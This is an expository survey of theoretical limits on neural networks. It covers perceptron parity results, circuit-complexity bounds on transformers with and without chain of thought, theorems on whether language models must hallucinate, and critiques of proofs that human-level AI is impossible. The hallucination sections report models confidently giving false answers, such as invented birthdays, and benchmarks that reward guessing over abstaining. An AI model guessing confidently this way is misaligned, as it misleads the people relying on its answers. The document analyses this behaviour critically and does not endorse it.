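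Tests that each depend on a fixed number of squares, wherever those squares are, also fail once the picture is large enough. Minsky and Papert report that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a perceptron needs tests that each depend on many hundreds of squares.

### Adding a layer

A network with a second layer of adjustable units can compute parity. Hidden unit 1 switches on if at least one square is black, hidden unit 2 if at least two are, and so on up to unit $n$. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 for an odd number of black squares and 0 for an even number. Each hidden unit is a perceptron with one-square tests. The theorem doesn't rule out this network because each hidden unit depends on all $n$ squares.

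Researchers knew in the 1960s that networks with enough hidden units could compute any yes-or-no function of a finite picture. But in a 1971 report to funding agencies, Minsky and Papert wrote that almost nothing was known about machines with a hidden layer of perceptrons, and that they believed such machines could do little more than a perceptron with small tests. The parity network is a counterexample to this conjecture.

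Many people nevertheless took the theorems as evidence against neural networks in general. Papert writes in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that people read the book as a proof that the approach was dead, although it had shown "something much less than this". He also admits that some hostility was behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting funds. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

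The field had lacked a good way to train hidden units. In the mid-1980s, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, popularized one that works backward from the error at the output to adjust the weights in every layer. Papert was not very impressed by a network that took 2,232 rounds of training to learn the two-square parity problem, which has only four possible inputs. His complaint about speed was separate from the question of possibility that the theorem had addressed.

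### Circuits with a fixed number of floors

The corresponding theorems for transformers compare them with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The gates are arranged in layers, and each gate takes its inputs from earlier layers or from the circuit's input. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$, up to some fixed power of $n$, but the number of layers stays the same.

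AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. For example, an AC⁰ circuit can check whether a string contains 101 by using one AND gate for each possible position and an OR gate to combine their outputs. TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a simple perceptron, so TC⁰ circuits are much like perceptrons stacked in a fixed number of layers. The parity network above shows that parity is in TC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ contains neither parity nor majority, so TC⁰ is strictly larger.

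Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P, but nobody has proved that P contains any other problems. The likely candidates are problems where each step of the solution seems to depend on the result of the previous step.

### Why a transformer fits in the building

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average of the lists for every position, giving more weight to the lists that best match that position. A small network then processes each position's result separately. Theorists assume that the number of layers is fixed while the input can be of any length. They usually also assume that each number has about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, which is enough to count them.

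Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how to translate such a model into a circuit:

1. Converting a token and its position into numbers takes a few floors of gates.
2. Computing how well two positions match takes a few more. There are $n^2$ pairs, but the circuit can handle all of them at once, side by side.
3. Averaging over $n$ positions means adding up $n$ numbers. Majority gates can do this in a fixed number of floors, but AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot.
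4. The small network at each position adds another fixed number of floors.

If one layer takes 30 floors, a model with 60 layers takes 1,800, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a billion. Every problem the model can solve this way is therefore in TC⁰. If each value has a fixed number of bits, step 3 no longer needs majority gates, and the model stays in AC⁰.

Both containments are unconditional theorems, but they rule out different things. A transformer with fixed precision provably cannot compute parity for every input length in a single pass. The theorem for logarithmic precision does not by itself rule out any problem in P, because TC⁰ might equal P. The common claim that transformers cannot solve inherently serial problems without a chain of thought therefore depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P.

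### Writing down intermediate steps

The circuit argument assumes that the model answers immediately. With a chain of thought, the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. The number of layers is still fixed, but the number of successive computations now grows with the length of the chain. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results for chains of different lengths:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
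|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Only problems that take at most about $n^2$ steps |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

All five rows hold for logarithmic precision. The results for chains of about $n$ tokens and for P use an idealized form of attention that averages equally over the best matches.

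A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To simulate it, the transformer writes one token per step, recording the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must compute which symbol the machine reads next. It adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

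The equivalence with P means that for every problem in P, some transformer with suitable weights solves it at every input length, though a single trained model may not solve them all. A chain of thought also doesn't remove the limits that apply to all machines, so a transformer with unlimited steps still cannot solve the halting problem.

### A limit that needs no unproved assumption

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for multi-layer transformers that does not depend on a conjecture. It applies to decoders, the type used in nearly all current chatbots, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The task is a series of lookups. Suppose a prompt lists each office's phone number, then each manager's office, then each employee's manager, and ends with the question "What is the phone number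 of Kim's manager?" The model has to find the manager, then the office, then the number. Because the question comes after the lists, the model can't pick out the relevant phone number while processing the list that contains it.

In the theorem, the tables have a particular form and the ones needed last come first and are by far the longest. Let a model have $L$ layers, with $H$ attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism) per layer, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number. It cannot solve every case of a task with $L$ successive lookups in a prompt of $n$ tokens if

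$$H d p \leq n^{\,2^{-4L}}.$$

The proof treats the parts of the prompt as players who exchange short messages, in one round per layer. It shows that after each round, a large set of possible tables would all have produced the same messages. After the last round, some of these tables require different answers, but the player who must answer cannot tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues also show that a small model with $L+1$ layers can do the task, as can a single-layer model that writes out $L$ intermediate results. An encoder, in which every position can draw on every other, needs only about $\log L$ layers. Their proof of the limit for decoders relies on information flowing only one way, and a similar bound for encoders would settle long-standing open questions about circuits.

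The bound guarantees failure only on prompts far longer than any realistic one. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that the shortest such prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, is about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. For a model of the same width with only two layers, it would still be about $10^{1218}$ tokens. Real models may fail on much shorter prompts, but this theorem does not show that they do.

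### Experiments with and without a chain of thought

The theorems don't settle what happens at practical lengths, so researchers have measured it. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether many short chains of thought can replace a long one, using a task related to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem. A model receives a list of links between numbered points and must say which of two targets is connected to the starting point.

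A majority vote over many short chains of thought cannot always replace one long chain. The proof covers the extreme case, where the short chains have constant length, and assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as $\log n$. Under that assumption, there is a problem that one chain of polynomial length can solve, but on some inputs a vote over polynomially many constant-length chains does no better than guessing. The vote adds only one more majority gate to the short chains, so the whole procedure stays in TC⁰.

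The experiments used mazes with a series of junctions. A path of three links and a path of five links led from each junction to the next, and a third path led to a dead end. Each small four-layer transformer learned from one kind of worked example, which showed the shortest route, a route that might include detours, or a complete search with its dead ends. The number of training tokens was the same for each kind. In mazes with five junctions, the model trained on complete searches always found a valid route. The model trained on routes with detours succeeded 11.16% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes never did.

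The shortest-route model behaved as if it were choosing at random at each junction. There are three ways out of the first junction and four unused ones at each later junction, so a random walker takes the short path every time with probability

$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{4}} = \frac{1}{768}.$$

At that rate, it would take about 530 independent attempts to have an even chance of one success, and each additional junction would quadruple that number. Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on another maze. They did no better than chance without a chain of thought and very well with a long one, but their accuracy rose noticeably only after about a thousand tokens.

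Mirtaheri and colleagues designed these mazes to defeat short chains, so the size of the gap doesn't generalize to other tasks. They also found that once the chain was long enough, making more attempts was a better use of computing than lengthening the chain further.

Kurtulush tested three models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on ordinary benchmarks. In one condition the models had to answer at once, usually within 32 tokens, and in the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. For the largest model, the gap depended strongly on how many calculations a problem required:

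| Calculations required | Problems | Correct without a chain of thought | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row compares 1 correct answer out of 14 with 13 out of 14. The overall gap was still 60 to 65 points on a version of the benchmark with different names and numbers, so memorized answers don't explain it.

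One of the predictions that Kurtulush registered in advance failed. Kurtulush expected a chain of thought to lower accuracy on two tests that consist mostly of factual questions, but accuracy there stayed the same or rose by up to 4.6 points. A chain of thought did lower the smallest model's accuracy on a programming test by 28.7 points, for reasons that remain unclear.

These results fit the idea that models struggle to do many dependent steps in a single pass. They don't confirm the complexity theory, because a chain of thought also gives the model more computing time, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of working in sequence. The paper labels the mathematics problems "P-complete", meaning among the hardest in P, but this label only makes sense for problems that can grow without limit. A circuit of fixed depth can easily solve a school problem with eight steps.

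### What training finds

A theorem about what a machine can express proves only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For perceptrons, a convergence theorem guarantees that training eventually finds the right weights if there are any. Minsky and Papert point out that trying every possible setting in turn would also find them, so the important question is how long training takes. For some tasks, they found that the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. Some weights must also be so much larger than others that no practical device of the time could have stored them. Shoshani and Shamir's work on fixed parities showed that training can also fail on a rule that a small network can represent.

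One task in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is like a game with five cups, one of which hides a ball. The model reads a list of rearrangements and has to say where the ball ends up. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow as $\log n$. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the game for every number of moves without a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent teaches a one-layer transformer to solve it step by step, from examples that give the ball's position after every move.

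How well the model handles games longer than those it trained on depends on the structure of the task. A model trained to follow a six-position dial through short sequences can handle much longer ones, but with the cups it can handle only a fixed multiple of its training length. Exactly one turn takes the dial from position 2 to position 4, while 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five cups move the ball from cup 2 to cup 4. According to the analysis, having so many rearrangements with the same effect on the ball spreads the model's attention over moves that don't matter at the current step.

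Further training on the model's own solutions overcomes this. Once the model can solve games of a certain length, training on its solutions lets it solve games twice as long, and repeating this takes it to the maximum length in the setting. The proof covers a simplified transformer on an artificial task, but Mirtaheri and colleagues saw something similar in their mazes. They took the model trained on routes with detours and trained it further on answers of its own that a checker had verified. In mazes with three junctions, its success rate rose from 21.16% to 92.02% after four rounds. Its chains of thought also became longer and included backtracking, which was absent from the original examples.

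### The price of escaping

These limits apply to particular architectures, so a change to the architecture can remove them. A hidden layer lets a network of perceptrons compute parity, one more layer lets a small decoder complete an additional lookup, and a chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute from TC⁰ to P. Anyone who uses one of these theorems to argue that AI in general is limited would have to show that developers cannot make the relevant change or lack the resources to make it.

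The change requires more computation. The hidden layer for parity needs $n$ units with $n$ connections each, or 100 million connections for a grid of 100 by 100 squares. For transformers, the main drawback is time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to write a chain of thought one token after another, and more processors cannot remove that wait. Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens involves about 500,000 comparisons per attention head. Adding a chain of 10,000 tokens brings the number to about 60 million.

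Some tasks also require a long chain of thought. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably combine two lookups if the tables are large compared with the layer. A chain of thought makes longer series of lookups possible, but in the worst case the number of tokens needed grows at least in proportion to the square root of the problem's size, so making the problem 100 times as large raises this minimum about tenfold.

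## Whether language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

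Several theorems concern whether a language model can avoid stating falsehoods. They differ in what counts as a falsehood, which models they cover and whether a model may decline to answer, so "inevitable" means something different in each.

### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a language model as any program that returns a string of text for every string it is given. It represents the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

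The proof is a diagonal argument. It starts with a list of all the models under consideration, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what models 1 and 2 answer, and so on.

| | 1. Capital of France? | 2. What is 3 + 4? | 3. Is a shark a fish? |
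|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Paris | 7 | Yes |
| Model 2 | Paris | 8 | Yes |
| Model 3 | Lyon | 7 | No |
| "Truth" | Anything but Paris | Anything but 7 or 8 | Anything but yes or no |

By this construction, model 1 is wrong on every question, and model 1,000 is wrong from the thousandth question on. Every model on the list therefore answers infinitely many questions wrongly, whatever its design and training data. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing models. For a single model that may take longer, they apply the same construction to the list of its training stages. They conclude that every computable model must hallucinate.

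The mathematics is right, but the construction has very little to do with facts. The table gives France a capital other than Paris only because model 1 answered "Paris". Xu and colleagues apply the result to actual models on the ground that "the formal world is a part of the real world", but that step doesn't follow. The theorem establishes that for each list of models there is *some* truth function that they all get wrong. People want a model that is right about one particular truth function, which nobody chose to contradict the model.

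Xu and colleagues also name tasks that are too hard for polynomial-time models. One is listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n = 40$ there are about a trillion strings, so no chatbot will finish the list, but it can truthfully reply that the list is too long. Similarly, if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time model can't decide the satisfiability of every formula, but it can report when it has failed to decide.

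The paper acknowledges two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, although the formal definition counts any output other than the correct one as an error. The theorem for single models also does not apply to a model that uses a database or search engine. The proof makes the truth depend on the model's answers, but if the model takes its answers from a database that someone compiled from the truth, the answers depend on the truth instead.

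### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthen the negative result by showing that there is a single truth that every computable model errs on, even when questions may have several acceptable answers. This truth can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs. They then prove that, whatever the truth is, a learner can make the probability of a false answer as small as anyone likes, provided it has enough training examples, all with acceptable answers, and later questions come from the same distribution as the examples.

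The two results are compatible because the probability that a user asks any of an infinite set of questions can be tiny. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets only the first 20 questions right is wrong on infinitely many others, but the probability that a user asks one of those is $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million.

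Real questions are similar, because users rarely type more than 10,000 characters. There are finitely many strings up to that length and infinitely many longer ones. The learner in the proof memorizes pairs of questions and answers, and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With enough examples, it has seen nearly all the short questions users ask, so it rarely returns a blank.

Nobody could collect that many examples. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{28}$ strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the textbook no-free-lunch theorem to show that, in the worst case, the number of examples any learner needs grows exponentially with the maximum string length. They argue that the memorizer, though not proposed as a practical method, succeeds without any assumption that would rule out the contrarian truth of the diagonal argument, so that argument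 can't be what makes actual models hallucinate. If hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is in the data or the training method.

A simpler reason to doubt that the infinite set matters is that an actual model has only finitely many possible inputs, so a large enough table could in principle hold a correct answer to each.

Whether a small probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare this to data compression, where engineers ignore a huge number of possible messages because they almost never occur. But a service that answered a billion questions a day with an error probability of one in a million would give about 1,000 false answers a day.

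### Facts that appear only once

Unlike the diagonal argument, statistical proofs give an error rate. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider facts that follow no rule, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a million documents each state one such fact, all of them true, and 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once. If we set aside one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears in none of the others. A new document is in nearly the same position, so about 20% of new documents will state a fact that isn't in the collection. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

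A model that predicts new documents well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in its training data. A few of these are true, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the false ones. Far more are false, because for every lunch someone ate there are countless others they could have eaten. As a result, close to 20% of the statements the model generates are false.

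The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. She can be calibrated without being a good forecaster, for example by giving the yearly average every day. For language models, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, for each group, that probability equals the average frequency of those statements in real text.

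Their bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq s - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $s$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, and $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of true and false statements of this type. In the example, if there are a million false statements for every true one and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is $20\% - 0\% - 0.03\% - 0.7\%$, or about 19.3%.

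A model that only repeated its training documents would never state a falsehood. But it would assign zero probability to statements that make up 20% of new text, so its miscalibration would be 20% and the bound would drop below zero.

The proof assumes that documents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and, in its simplest form, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also covers only arbitrary facts, which excludes arithmetic because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. The theorem doesn't explain why models invent article titles, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, because the title of a published article usually appears many times, for example on the author's web page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. They also write that their result should not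 "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues extended this work to errors of every kind by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts from the training distribution and the other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all possible errors. A language model can serve as the judge. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The inequality is

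$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- $|V|$ is the number of valid texts.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own output has a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often real text does.

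The proof starts with $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, which is the share of real text below the threshold plus the share of possible errors above it, because the two halves of the test have equal weight. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the share of possible errors above it is at most the probability that the model generates such an error. The share of real text below the threshold is at most $\delta$ more than the share of the model's output there. That output consists of errors and valid texts, and the valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

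For a model that responds to prompts, $|V|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and $|E|$ the smallest number of erroneous ones. Suppose a model answers questions about birthdays, and the training data lack the date for 20% of the questions. The model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability on those questions. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date when used as a judge. It therefore misjudges only the real dates, which are half of the items on these questions, or 10% of all items. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date, $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $2 \times 10 - 0.5$, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

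Kalai and colleagues summarize one consequence by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, pretrained models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem is weaker. For $N$ training examples, it also subtracts

$$\frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt N}.$$

With a million examples, this term is 11.8 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is below 8%. With 100 million, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. They also prove that some calibrated learner has an error rate close to 20%, so no one can raise the bound much.

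Other errors come from a poor model, and a better one can remove them. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Given either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time on average. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

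*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors in pretraining, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

### Answering "I don't know"

Suppose the birthday model now says "I don't know" whenever the training data lack the date. Its error rate falls to zero, but $\delta$ rises to 20% because the model is almost certain to say "I don't know" where real text would give a date. The inequality therefore still holds. To avoid errors on facts of this type, a model must depart from the statistics of its training text.

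Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. If $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling the total to 1 would reduce the loss. So $\delta$ is zero for any model that is at a minimum of the loss and flexible enough to make this adjustment. But developers then train models further, with other goals. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

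Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database with the answers to a fixed set of questions, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. This system fails on nearly every input under the formal definition used by Xu and colleagues. The disagreement is about whether declining to answer counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions are unanswerable, but argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

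To abstain at the right times, a model needs some way to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which researchers could detect hallucinations using a model's internal weights, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

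"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$ points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. Answering improves its expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

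### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

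The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to all three models, so it can't explain why one guesses nearly fifteen times as often as another. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% rate for an earlier Google model. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 91% and the 4% are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026.

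A low rate doesn't require a strong model. In September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, and a program that refused every question would score 0%. But Gemini 4 Carbon did not get its low rate by refusing nearly everything, since it also had the highest net score, 54, on a scale that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, its rate and net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest.

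That 5% is the figure to compare with the statistical bounds, which are on errors as a share of all responses. But the benchmark doesn't test those bounds, because its questions are not a random sample of the training text and the models have all had further training.

The spread shows that current models share no lower limit anywhere near 59% and that much of the guessing is avoidable, but not that a model can reach zero and still answer most of what people ask. That depends on how well the model can tell what it knows from what it would be guessing. The statistical theorems don't limit this ability, because a model can recognize that it has never seen someone's birthday without being able to tell which date is right.

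## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible

Some authors have argued that no machine can match human intelligence, or that no machine can learn to do so. They draw on Gödel's theorem, NP-hardness, the mathematics of complex systems and undecidability. None of their arguments proves its conclusion. The mathematics is often sound, and the error is usually in applying it to human-level AI.

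One way to find the error is to check whether the same reasoning implies that machines can't do something they already do. If it does, there is a mistake somewhere. Another is to check whether the argument would also rule out the human brain, a physical object that learns from limited data in limited time. Anyone who claims that no physical system can do this has to explain how people do it.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

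In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove every true statement about whole numbers. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this result shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still counts this argument among the main challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

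Lucas and Penrose argue that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind, because for any machine, a person can work out a truth that the machine cannot. The argument is easiest to follow with the halting problem. Suppose a tester is never wrong about whether a program stops, because it may answer "don't know". As in Turing's proof, someone can write a program D that stops if the tester's answer is that D never stops, and otherwise runs forever. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the tester never gives one. D therefore runs forever, which we can work out but the tester cannot report.

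The argument's weak point is its assumption that the tester is never wrong. Without that assumption, we can prove only that *if* the tester is never wrong, D never stops, and a machine can prove that too. We might be able to check the assumption for a simple tester. But Lucas and Penrose need it for a program that reproduces everything a mathematician can work out, and nobody could confirm by reading such a program that it never makes a mistake. Gottlob Frege spent years on a much shorter text, a set of axioms for arithmetic, and didn't notice that they contradicted each other until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902.

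If human mathematicians make mistakes, a machine that imitates them will too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit a machine that sometimes asserts falsehoods. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried that arguments of this kind assume human infallibility.

Turing answered the argument in 1950, before Lucas made it. He accepted that for any particular machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. A second machine could contain the first tester plus the fact that D never stops, although it would fail on a different program.

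The same trick works on people. Suppose Lucas is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If he says "no", he is wrong because he has just answered "no", and if he says "yes", he is wrong because he hasn't. If he stays silent, the correct answer is "no", which everyone except Lucas can correctly say. His inability to answer correctly doesn't show that he is less intelligent than everyone else.

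Even if people had an advantage on such questions, it would matter little for most work. For example, AI models proved the lower bound on the permanent even though Gödel's theorem applies to them.

### Learning human behavior from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they argue that no practical method can find such a program by learning from data, because the task is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

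They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as $n$ bits, with a behavior $b$. The set $B$ contains all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ contains the ones that people might display in situation $s$. The examples have no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ with a description no longer than $K$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, satisfies

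$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing behaviors at random. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be very small, as long as they don't fall below $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. Suppose $n$ is 100, both quantities are $1/n$, and there are two possible behaviors, one of which is right. Then the method may fail 99 times out of 100, and when it succeeds, its program only has to be right in 51% of situations.

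Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that no polynomial-time method can do even this. The proof is a reduction, which shows that such a method could also be used to solve a problem known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, a version of the one in Hirahara's theorem. Given a source of labelled $n$-bit strings and a size limit $k$, the task is to tell whether some efficient program within the limit is always right, or whether none is right with probability above $\frac12 + 2^{-n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In the second case, if $n = 100$ and $\gamma = ½$, no such program is right more than 50.1% of the time.

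Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, set $K$ equal to $k$, and run the method on examples from the source.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

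If a perfect program exists, the method has a small but real chance of success on each run. With a 1% chance per run, 500 runs all fail less than 1% of the time, and a million fresh examples are plenty to tell 51% from 50.1%. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, the method can't produce one however often it runs. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would efficiently distinguish the two cases. That is impossible if some problems in NP have no efficient randomized algorithm, and the Ingenia Theorem is conditional on that assumption.

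Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under rigorous tests. They extend these conclusions to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a practical way to make the pieces and join them would be a practical way to make the whole.

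### Human data and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is flawed because the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes. Van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human behavior when they explain the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that an efficient program can sample from.

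The reduction needs the broader meaning. It gives Dr. Ingenia's method strings from Hirahara's construction, which have no connection with people. A method that learns well from human behavior might fail completely on those strings. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works if the method has to work for every distribution. But then the task is to learn any efficiently computable rule from examples, and Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known this to be infeasible in general.

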